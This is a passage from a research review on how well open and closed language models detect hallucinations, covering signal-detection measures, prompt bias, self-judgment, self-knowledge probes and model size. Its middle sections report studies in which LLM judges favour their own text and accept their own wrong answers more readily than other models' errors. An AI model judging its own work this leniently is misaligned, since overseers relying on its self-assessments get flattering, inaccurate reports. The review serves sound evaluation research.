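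A rough correction is to raise every score below 50% to 50%, as if those models had given readable verdicts at random. The gap between the closed and open averages then shrinks from 19 points to 8 in question answering, from 27 to 14 in dialogue, and from 11 to 4 in summarisation. The remaining gap is better evidence of a real difference. Answer bias can't lift a model much above 50% when half the items are false, so ChatGPT's 72% in dialogue must reflect some ability to tell true from false.

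*CodeJudge-Eval* (2024), which asked models to judge computer programs, also found a problem with unreadable replies. Closed models rarely failed to give a usable verdict, while the open models Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek Coder often did. Some open models refused, and others started writing code instead of judging it. Including one worked example in the prompt reduced these failures.

*From Misleading Queries to Accurate Answers* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) tested newer open models on HaluEval. Llama 3.2 3B scored only 27.2% in summarisation, and 57.4% after training that included practice in answering "YES" or "NO". Since 57.4% is not far above chance, much of the improvement may have come from giving readable verdicts. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-14B scored 62.7% in question answering, 70.5% in dialogue and 73.2% in summarisation. It roughly matched ChatGPT's 2023 scores in the first two tasks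 and scored nearly 15 points higher in the third.

Closed models can fail in this way too. In *TriEval* (2026), Claude Haiku scored 0% on a truthfulness test even though it could answer correctly. The prompt required a single letter, but Claude wrote a full explanation, and the scoring program could not find the letter in it. Three open models followed the instruction and answered every question correctly.

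Deniz and colleagues warn that many evaluations do not publish how they read replies, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens. The group's platform counts "I do not know" as a pass in its hallucination tests and as a failure in its tests of excessive refusal.

### Separating discrimination from bias

The discrimination index mentioned earlier, written d′, comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for d′ and for a matching measure of bias, c:

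d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The index d′ is 0 for a detector that flags true and false statements equally often, and rises as the difference between the two rates grows. The criterion c measures bias. It is positive for a detector that flags too rarely and negative for one that flags too often.

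The imaginary wary, even-handed and trusting detectors described earlier all have an accuracy of 75%. The wary and trusting detectors discriminate better, with a d′ of 1.77 compared with 1.35 for the even-handed one, but their badly placed cut-offs lower their accuracy. With a cut-off in the middle, either would be right about 81% of the time.

HaluEval reports how many false items ChatGPT missed, which makes it possible to estimate d′ for two tasks. In question answering, ChatGPT missed 3,109 of roughly 5,000 false answers, which implies a recall of 38% and a false-alarm rate of 13%. In dialogue, it missed 891, for a recall of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 37%. Its d′ was about 0.8 in question answering and 1.2 in dialogue. ChatGPT's bias therefore depended on the task, leaning against flagging answers and toward flagging dialogue.

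#### What reasoning changed

The same measures show how chain of thought changed the results in the tests by Kadotani and colleagues. If a test has equal numbers of true and false sentences, the false-alarm rate equals recall × (1 − precision) / precision. GPT-3.5 Turbo without chain of thought had a recall of 0.219 and a precision of 0.851, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. The table applies the formula to all their results.

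| Model | Chain of thought | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 21.9% | 3.8% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 58.2% | 11.3% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | No | 23.3% | 3.5% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Yes | 58.4% | 10.4% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 52.4% | 9.4% | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 68.5% | 8.3% | 1.9 | 0.5 |

Reasoning improved discrimination in all three models, but it also made the two closed ones much more likely to call a sentence false. GPT-3.5 Turbo's false-alarm rate tripled. If it had stayed at 3.8%, a d′ of 1.4 would have given a recall of about 36% instead of 58%, so less than half of the 36-point gain in recall came from better discrimination. Llama's false-alarm rate fell slightly, so a greater tendency to call sentences false can't explain its gain.

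Answer bias also exaggerates the difference between the models. Without reasoning, Llama's recall was 29 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo's. If Llama had had GPT-4 Turbo's false-alarm rate, its lead would have been only about 10 points. Llama still had the highest d′ in both conditions, although its own sentences may have been easier to judge.

The figures for Llama are less certain. On a balanced set, its recall and precision imply an accuracy of 71.5% without reasoning and 80.1% with it, but the published figures are 68.6% and 78.9%. The accuracies of the other two models match their recall and precision. Llama judged only a sample of the sentences, and that sample might not have been balanced. The published figures would fit if 55% of the sentences were false in one condition and 53% in the other, but both conditions should have used the same sentences. With those shares, Llama's d′ would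 be about 1.3 and 1.8, so the conclusion hardly changes.

Small differences in d′ are not meaningful, because the formula assumes that a detector's scores for true and false statements are equally spread out. Cacioli (2026) tested this assumption in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, using the probabilities that three small open models gave to their own answers. The assumption failed in all 42 conditions. The choice of measure could also reverse a ranking. Mistral 7B discriminated better than Llama 3 8B on a version of d′ that allows for unequal spread (1.97 against 1.39), but worse on AUROC (0.71 against 0.77). Cacioli warns that the method of grouping the scores probably inflated Mistral's 1.97.

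#### Newer judges

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports both error rates for recent models, so d′ can be calculated directly. Most of the judges were decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text, so they can't give an unreadable reply. The judges looked for factual contradictions in chatbot responses and saw only the user's request and the response. People marked the naturally occurring errors in FAVABench, and GPT-4o inserted the errors in HADTest. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound responses that a judge passes.

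| Test set | Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVABench | GPT-6 Sol | 83% | 48% | 67.3% | 1.0 |
| FAVABench | GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 63% | 65.6% | 1.3 |
| FAVABench | Perplexity's 27B model | 72% | 42% | 65.2% | 0.8 |
| HADTest | GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 12% | 80.4% | 1.8 |
| HADTest | GPT-6 Luna | 73% | 27% | 73.0% | 1.2 |
| HADTest | Perplexity's 27B model | 59% | 6% | 76.8% | 1.8 |

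On HADTest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol led Perplexity's much cheaper model by 3.6 points in balanced accuracy, but the two had the same d′, so the lead came from a better-placed cut-off. On FAVABench, all three judges had nearly the same balanced accuracy, although GPT-6 Luna flagged far more sound responses than the Perplexity model. GPT-6 Luna had the highest d′ on one set and the lowest on the other, so neither set alone gives a reliable ranking. Both sets are also small, with 120 contradictions in HADTest and 224 in FAVABench.

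### How the prompt moves the verdict

A model that gives the same answer every time may still have useful information about which statements are true. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" to all 1,200. It always gave "YES" a higher probability than "NO", but the difference was usually larger for valid conclusions. Ranking the conclusions by that difference gave an AUROC of 0.89.

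A new cut-off, fitted on different logical structures from those in the test, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The examples moved the model's scores to the middle of the range and left their order mostly unchanged.

Villuri and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters, using 120 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell as the scores moved away from the cut-off (rank correlation −0.93), but the models' ability to rank the conclusions changed much less. When the answers were arbitrary letters, one larger model ranked the conclusions almost exactly backwards (AUROC 0.03), which a new cut-off can't fix.

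Unreadable replies were a separate problem in the same study. Qwen3-8B wrote neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 of its 1,200 replies and scored 84.8% overall. On the readable replies alone, it scored 93.7%, about the same as the smaller Qwen3-4B. The study tested logic problems, so the exact figures may not apply to remembered facts.

A prompt can also change a model's bias by indicating how common errors are. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told open models that 20%, 50% or 80% of a set of texts came from an AI, then asked who wrote each text. Pretrained models adjusted their answers too little, and most post-trained models adjusted them too much. HaluEval's prompts, which describe several kinds of hallucination before the request for a verdict, might have had a similar effect on chat models, but nobody has shown this.

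Some evidence points the other way. In *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025) found that open models' performance varied between models but was consistent across prompts. The models compared a paraphrase or translation with its original text, which may make their verdicts less dependent on the prompt's wording than when they have to rely on memory.

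### Is a biased detector simply a bad one?

Arguably, none of this matters in practice, because users receive verdicts, not d′. A detector that flags everything is useless to them, even if its hidden scores rank statements well. By that standard, the small open models of 2023 were bad detectors.

A detector that flags every reply is useless, but so is one that passes every reply, and Davinci002's 80.42% accuracy on general replies is about what the second would score. The gap on these replies therefore doesn't show that Davinci002 is better at detecting hallucinations. Which constant answer does less harm depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a hallucination is ten times as bad as a false alarm, always answering "No" to the 5,000 replies does 9,770 units of harm, and always answering "Yes" does 4,023. Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, so it favours always answering "No",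 even though that catches no hallucinations.

Bias is also much easier to fix than poor discrimination. A developer can move the cut-off if the model's probabilities are available, or add examples to the prompt if they are not. But the fix has to be repeated for each prompt. In the study by Villuri and colleagues, a cut-off fitted to one wording gave 77–83% accuracy on similar wordings but only 63–75% on others.

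Changing the cut-off doesn't help a model that can't do the task. When Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B where an ant would end up after four to six moves on a grid, it again answered "YES" every time, but this time its scores had an AUROC of only 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat had any useful information about HaluEval's general replies. Their probabilities for "Yes" and "No" would show this, and anyone can still measure them because both models are open.

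## Whether models judge their own errors differently from another model's

ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers and then judged them, and GPT-4o both wrote and judged the errors in Halluverse-M³. Every open model in those tests judged another model's text. If models find their own errors easier to recognise than another model's, each test gave one closed model an advantage unrelated to its general skill, or a disadvantage if they find them harder.

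Authorship must have only a small effect on HaluEval's overall gap between closed and open models, because five of the six closed models were judging text written by another model, ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, the closed average falls only from 59.8% to 59.3% in question answering and from 63.5% to 61.8% in dialogue. Authorship matters more for self-detection, in which every model judges its own errors.

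There are good reasons to expect models to be either worse or better at detecting their own errors than another model's. The gap in knowledge that caused an error can also prevent the model from detecting it, while a model trained on different text may have learned the right answer. GPT-4's repeated error about Willis Smith's college may be an example. But a model may also have information about its own answer that no other model has, which researchers call privileged self-knowledge. If it gave several dates similar probabilities before writing "3 July", the same parameters should produce similar uncertainty when it checks the date, whereas another model would have only the date itself.

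### Separating a self-advantage from general skill

A model may judge its own answers poorly because its errors are subtle, and another model may judge them better simply because it knows more. To separate these effects, every model should answer the same questions and then judge every model's answers, both right and wrong, in a new conversation that doesn't show which model wrote them. This grid uses invented figures to show each judge's balanced accuracy.

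| Judge | A's answers | B's answers | C's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (closed) | 69% | 80% | 85% |
| Model B (open) | 65% | 64% | 75% |
| Model C (open) | 60% | 65% | 64% |

Model A is the best judge of each model's answers, and C's answers are easier than A's for all three models to judge. The models average 65.7% when judging their own answers and 71.7% when judging another model's, so they are 6 points worse at judging their own. Differences in judging skill and answer difficulty cancel out in this comparison because both averages include each model equally often as judge and as author.

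A would lead B by 4 points on a test built only from A's answers, as HaluEval was from ChatGPT's, but by 10 points on C's answers, which neither of them wrote. The calculation assumes that the effects of skill, difficulty and authorship are additive. It can also miss part of a self-effect if two models come from the same family and share gaps in knowledge.

### What crossed tests have found

*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) used a grid like this to test five open models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters. The models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Each model then estimated the probability that each answer was right, without training for the task. The table shows the AUROC.

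| Judge | Mistral's answers | Qwen2.5's | Llama 3.1's | Qwen3's | Gemma 3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Models averaged 0.685 when judging their own answers and 0.694 when judging other models' answers, so there is no sign that models are generally better at judging their own. Mistral did much better on its own answers than on any other model's, but all five judges did best on Mistral's answers, so most of its apparent advantage comes from how easy those answers were to assess. A judge's general skill mattered far more than whether it had written the answer, and Qwen3 was the best judge of every model's answers.

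Two studies of medical images found that models were worse at judging their own answers than other models' answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge every wrong answer that any of them had given, without telling them which model had written it, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than the other models' errors, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's errors were. The study used only wrong answers, so a general tendency to accept familiar-looking answers, right or wrong, could explain the result.

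*PROVE* (2026) used AUROC, which takes account of right answers as well as wrong ones, and found that each of four models was worst at judging its own answers. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because each model did worst on a different set of answers. GPT-5.4 had an AUROC of 0.80 on its own answers, while the other three models had about 0.64 or 0.65 on theirs. However, a model that misreads a scan may well misread it again when checking its answer, so the effect could be weaker for remembered facts.

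In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three closed models judged their own and each other's mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own work, but it also approved more of its own correct work (93%) than of GPT-5's (85%). Its failure to catch its own errors may therefore partly reflect a bias towards accepting its own work, whether or not it is correct. All three models were best at catching errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three.

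Few tests have both open and closed models judge their own and each other's answers. In the small one by Yehuda and colleagues, described earlier, any disadvantage GPT-3 had in judging its own answers about books was smaller than its lead in skill over the two Llama 2 models. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) collected 413,562 usable verdicts on other models' answers to a harder version of MMLU, so cost is not the main obstacle to a larger test. But there still seems to be no test in which the leading closed and open models all judge their own and each other's natural errors about remembered facts.

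### Judges that favour their own text

A model might also overlook its own errors because it prefers its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each choose the better of two news summaries, one of which the model had written itself. For each pair of models, the two models' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. The total would have been 100% if both had judged only by quality and agreed on what quality was.

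GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries grew roughly in line with this skill. The evidence is weaker for Llama 2, which reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries changed places, compared with 25% for GPT-4. A text also has no single correct summary, so a model that prefers its own is not necessarily wrong.

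*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with checkable answers instead. The stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, because those answers were more often right. But when the open model Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on MMLU. Stronger models made fewer errors but were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

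This could still have little to do with authorship, because a model that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge voted for its own wrong answer more often than for the other model's, the difference would be a preference for its own work.

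About 90% of the measured self-preference disappeared across the tests. On MMLU, however, seven of eleven open models still favoured their own wrong answers. On average, Qwen2.5-72B put a 62% probability on its own wrong answer being better than the right one, compared with about 43% for other models' wrong answers. The difference was close to zero for Llama 3.1 8B. These comparisons used few questions, only 50 for Qwen2.5-72B, but they suggest that large models can be more lenient towards their own factual errors than towards those of other models.

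GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern on news summaries. It was about 20 percentage points less likely to choose the worse of two summaries when it had written that summary itself than when another model had. GPT-5 decided which summaries were better, so the result depends partly on GPT-5's judgments, but it is still a reason not to assume that closed models favour their own output.

### The same error in the user's message

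A model can also treat an error differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked models questions such as "What is the answer of 1 + 1?" and inserted the wrong answer, 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continued the conversation. Tsui measured how often it reached the right answer in each case and calculated a "blind spot":

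blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply / accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

On simple questions of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message but only 42.7% of the time when it was in its own reply, a blind spot of 57%. Averaged over three sets of questions, the blind spot was 41% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 53% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%. The models were clearly able to correct many of these errors but failed to do so when the errors were in their own replies.

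Tsui attributes the open models' blind spot to post-training on polished answers. In the ordinary instruction datasets he examined, the typical example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However", while two large datasets written by reasoning models typically had dozens or more per example. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot even without the added "Wait".

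Tsui had planted these errors, so the experiment shows the effect of where an error appears but not of who made it. He therefore moved errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected into the user's message. Llama 3.1 8B then corrected 10.8% of 130 factual errors, and Qwen2.5-7B corrected 5.3% of 76. These low rates are consistent with models often lacking the knowledge to fix their own mistakes, though the models may have doubted more answers than they could correct.

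HaluEval places the text to be judged in the user's message, so this blind spot can't explain its results. The blind spot matters more for a chatbot that has to detect an error midway through its own reply.

### How much the question gives away

Privileged self-knowledge might also help a model predict whether it will answer correctly. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict their own success and each other's from the question alone. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures reveal little, because Llama answered about 78% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done as well.

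The AUROC, which is more informative, averaged 0.755 when the models predicted their own success and 0.743 when they predicted each other's. When they could also see the answers, it averaged 0.813 for their own and 0.830 for each other's. Qwen was much better than Llama at judging Llama's answers (0.875 against 0.788), which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge.

A model may be able to predict its success without knowing anything special about itself, because some questions are harder than others. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured how well success can be predicted from the question alone. They used sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained a classifier on these numbers to predict whether Llama 3 8B would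 answer correctly. The encoder has very little factual knowledge and no access to Llama's activations.

Seo and colleagues describe three shortcuts that such a classifier can use:

- **Subject.** If Llama is good at science and weak in history, the classifier can predict failure on every history question.
- **Form.** A question with two possible answers gives even a guesser a 50% chance, while an open question gives almost none.
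- **Incomplete answer keys.** Daniel Bernoulli worked in several fields, but one dataset accepts only "physics". Other correct answers count as hallucinations, and the classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

The researchers compared the classifier with a probe on Llama's hidden states from just before it answered. They also made harder versions of the tests by removing two-option questions, using different subjects for training and testing, or both. The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

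| Question set | Question only | Probe | Question only, harder version | Probe, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

On ParaRel, the probe had an AUROC of 0.89, but the question alone gave 0.83, so the probe's score is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it appears. In the harder version, both scores fell sharply, but the probe's lead grew from 6 points to 13. Its lead also grew on HotpotQA, but it shrank from 15 points to 7 on Explain, which requires long answers. Llama 3 70B showed similar patterns. On questions from HaluEval, the question alone also gave an AUROC of 0.68.

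Seo and colleagues treat the probe's lead as the model's real self-awareness, but this is only a rough estimate. It assumes that the two sources of information can be added together, and the probe may pick up details of the question that the small encoder misses. The classifier also learned from Llama's own right and wrong answers. By this measure, a person's knowledge that they are bad at history would count as a shortcut, even though it is a kind of self-knowledge.

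Their criticism is stronger against SelfAware, a dataset that tests whether models recognise unanswerable questions. It labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" as unanswerable regardless of what a particular model knows. A high score on such questions shows that a model understands them, but not that it knows the limits of its own knowledge.

In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) found better evidence of model-specific predictions. They trained open models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger model. Prompting alone did not produce reliable decisions. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen3-4B's F1, averaged over the two choices, rose from 0.51 to 0.80.

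To check whether the models had learned only which problems are generally hard, the researchers tested two of them, both Qwen models, on 722 programming problems. They measured how often each Qwen model and OLMoE, an unrelated open model, solved each problem in 32 attempts. The Qwen models' decisions had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success when OLMoE's success was held constant, but only 0.04 to 0.09 with OLMoE's success when their own was held constant.

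The decisions therefore reflected something specific to the Qwen models, although the correlations are modest and OLMoE is only one comparison. The correlations don't establish privileged access, because another model might learn the same pattern from Qwen's record. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B predicted its own success better after training on the records of eight models (AUROC 0.867) than after training on its own record alone (0.835). The larger training set may account for some of that gain.

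## How far stored knowledge and reasoning explain the gap

*The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a chatbot that dated the announcement of the Nokia 3510 phone to October 2002 instead of March 2002. Suppose two models judge from memory whether the chatbot was right. The first has stored the correct date, so it can answer "no". The second has learned only that Nokia announced many phones around that time. Nothing it knows contradicts October, so its answer depends on its bias toward "yes" or "no". If it says "no", it would probably also say "no" to March.

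A third model might not have stored the date but might have stored a magazine review of the phone from that summer. To reject October, it would also need to reason that the announcement must have come before the review.

Closed models may detect more falsehoods because they tend to be larger and so store more of the facts that contradict those falsehoods. Two earlier findings fit this explanation. Kadotani and colleagues got higher recall on popular facts, and ChatGPT judged HaluEval's answers better when it received the relevant facts.

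### Size and stored facts

Previous research estimates that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that storing an institution's founding year takes about 9 bits, even if the model has already learned the plausible range of years. Better training methods can't remove this storage requirement, because a model can't work out an arbitrary date by reasoning.

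Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.91), so each tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. Li found no evidence that newer models were more accurate than older ones of the same size.

Li also used the line to estimate the sizes of closed models, and several may be larger than any open model. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. Li also assumed that closed models store as much knowledge per parameter as open ones, so the estimates can't show whether closed developers fit more knowledge into the same number of parameters.

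### Which models hallucinate less

Li, Chen and colleagues built HaluEval 2.0 to measure how often models hallucinate when they answer questions. Eleven models from 2023 or earlier answered 8,770 questions. GPT-4 then listed the factual statements in each answer and judged from its own memory whether each was true. On a sample of ChatGPT's answers, GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones 91.5–94.7% of the time, depending on the subject. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucination, averaged over the models in each group.

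| Subject | Five closed models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | 31% | 55% |
| Finance | 40% | 51% |
| Science | 26% | 40% |
| Education | 42% | 61% |
| General knowledge | 51% | 71% |

The open models had only 7 or 13 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2-Chat hallucinated less than the 7-billion versions in every subject, but only by one to six points. At that rate, closing the average gap of 18 points would take roughly a twentyfold increase in size. Some closed models may have been that much larger, though two pairs of models are far too few for a reliable projection. The groups also overlapped, with the closed model Davinci003 hallucinating more often than Vicuna 13B in four of the five subjects.

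Hallucination varied with how often a subject appears in text for both closed and open models. Li and colleagues asked ChatGPT, a closed model, and Llama 2-Chat 7B, an open one, to introduce 1,000 subjects that they had sorted into ten groups by how often each appears in Wikipedia. Both models hallucinated least on the most common group, which made up a tenth of the subjects but more than 85% of the mentions.

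More training text did not reliably reduce hallucinations in a model of fixed size. Li and colleagues tested 11 versions of Baichuan 2 7B, an open model, saved at points between 0.2 and 2.4 trillion tokens of pretraining (a token is a word or part of a word). Scores on general benchmarks rose, but the hallucination rate fluctuated. Overall, it fell in biomedicine, science and general knowledge and rose in finance and education. A 7-billion-parameter model may be too small to store many rare facts, however much text it is trained on, but the experiment can't separate that explanation from changes in how the model phrased its answers.

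Detecting hallucinations and avoiding them are different abilities, but they seem to be related. Eight models appear in both HaluEval and HaluEval 2.0. The models that judged answers better in the first generally hallucinated less on general knowledge in the second, with a rank correlation of 0.67. This is weak evidence, because there are only eight models and one of them mostly gave unreadable verdicts.

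#### A newer test with much larger open models

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 open models and 10 closed ones, all from 2025 or earlier. Each question asked for a short overview of a randomly chosen subject, including three particular facts about it. For the actor Robin Williams, these were his occupation, place of birth and children. A model earned one point for each correct fact, one point for declining to answer, and nothing if its overview did not fit the subject. The researchers then adjusted the scores for question difficulty.

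The closed models averaged 55.94%, and the seven open models with at least 235 billion parameters averaged 48.32%. GPT-5 led with 65.60%. The best open model, GLM-4.5, scored 54.35%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 (52.71%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (51.41%). Including the eight smaller open models lowers the open average to 38.1% and puts the gap at about 18 points. Leaving them out removes more than half of that gap.

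Factors other than size also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B scored 49.04% and Qwen2.5-72B only 23.67%, although they have almost the same number of parameters. Qwen2.5-72B would have scored higher by declining every question, which would have earned about 33% before the adjustment for difficulty.

*KGHaluBench*, like HaluEval 2.0, measures models' knowledge and how often they decline to answer, not how well they detect false statements. It found that closed models had a modest knowledge advantage over large open ones, which should make them somewhat better at detection.

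### Detection at different sizes

Comparing models of different sizes from the same developer removes many other differences. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) did this with two closed families in *The Future of Facts*, asking about share-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models had to produce each fact, accept a true version and reject a false one, such as a basketball score off by a few points. The table averages the results over the three subjects and adds d′, calculated from how often the models rejected true versions and accepted false ones.

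| Model | Facts produced correctly | False statements rejected | True statements rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 75% | 11% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 56% | 22% | 0.9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 64% | 18% | 1.3 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 54% | 29% | 0.7 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 29% | 51% | −0.6 |

In both families, the smaller models rejected fewer of the false statements. GPT 5.4 Nano rejected true statements more often than false ones, and Davidson and colleagues describe its verdicts as random. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had stored nearly the same number of facts and distinguished true statements from false ones equally well; their recall differed because of bias. Closed models thus differ greatly from one another, even though none of these companies publishes the parameters of any model in the table.

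How much a model knows seems to matter more than which company developed it in this comparison. GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite come from different companies but produced a similar share of the facts, and they rejected 54% and 56% of the false statements. Flash Lite did better overall because it wrongly rejected fewer true statements.

The comparisons within open families are less complete, but in most of them the larger model also did better. In *MedHallu*, Qwen2.5-14B did better than Qwen2.5-7B when neither was given the source text, though the researchers had used the smaller model to help pick difficult falsehoods. In *ReFACT*, Gemma 3 27B did better than Gemma 3 12B at judging single answers but worse at choosing between two. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports that larger open models usually did better, with Llama 3.3 70B as an exception.

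*Grad Detect* (2026) reports the result that is hardest for this account to explain. Eleven models from several families judged whether their own answers to trivia questions were correct, and their judgments were between 49% and 54% accurate. Comparing repeated answers worked better for every model, with 57–64% accuracy. If a model can't use what it knows to judge its answers, making it larger may not help much, at least with that prompt.

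#### Giving every model the same facts

Ordinary comparisons between models can't show whether a large model detects more hallucinations because of its size or because it was trained on more text about the subject. Davidson and colleagues therefore taught invented facts to models from four open model families, using one model of about 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each family. One invented fact was that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". Each model was trained on ten paraphrases of each fact, but not on the test questions.

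All the models learned to judge statements about a fact before they could produce the fact. A model may therefore reject "October 2002" even if it could not have produced "March". The larger models generally learned faster. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to judge statements about those facts declined more slowly and stayed higher in the larger models. This is good evidence that size itself helps, because models of both sizes were trained on the same new facts.

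The experiment also showed that a false answer is harder for a model to reject if the model once learned it as true. After the researchers changed a fact and retrained the models, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as true. Their training text had never stated that the old answer was wrong.

#### Detectors that need little stored knowledge

If larger models do better because they know more, size should matter less when a task requires little knowledge. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) trained detectors on the activations of open models, mainly to find errors that can be checked against a supplied document. The largest model was 18 times the size of the smallest, but AUROC varied by only 2.3 points. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 8 billion. *Consistency Is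 the Key* (2025), which looks for contradictions between a model's answers, also reports similar performance across three sizes of Phi-3.

Checking a mathematical solution takes skill, even when the problem contains all the facts needed. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the smallest models gained nothing from checking their own solutions, although they could solve some of the problems. The relative gain from checking tended to grow with the logarithm of pretraining compute. Larger models may therefore be better at judging solutions as well as at remembering facts.

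#### Matching open and closed models for knowledge

The decisive test would be to take facts that both an open and a closed model can produce, alter each one, and ask both models to judge the true and false versions. If the closed model still did better, something other than having the fact stored would have to explain its advantage. None of the studies described so far ran this test.

*MedHallu* comes closest to measuring how much of the gap stored knowledge explains. It gave all the models the same source text, which cut GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2.5-14B by about four fifths. This probably overstates the role of knowledge, because with the text the task tested reading rather than memory, and both models scored so high that there was little room for a difference.

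### Do reasoning models judge their own answers better?

Before answering, reasoning models write a long chain of thought in which they may consider alternatives and revise earlier steps. OpenAI's o1 made the technique well known in 2024, and open models such as DeepSeek-R1 soon followed. The technique could have widened the gap only while closed developers were ahead in using it.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six open reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four base models, all with 32 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence on a ten-step scale. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 answered fewer correctly than the ordinary GLM-4 (57% compared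 with 64%), but it more reliably gave its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones (AUROC of 0.721 compared with 0.643).

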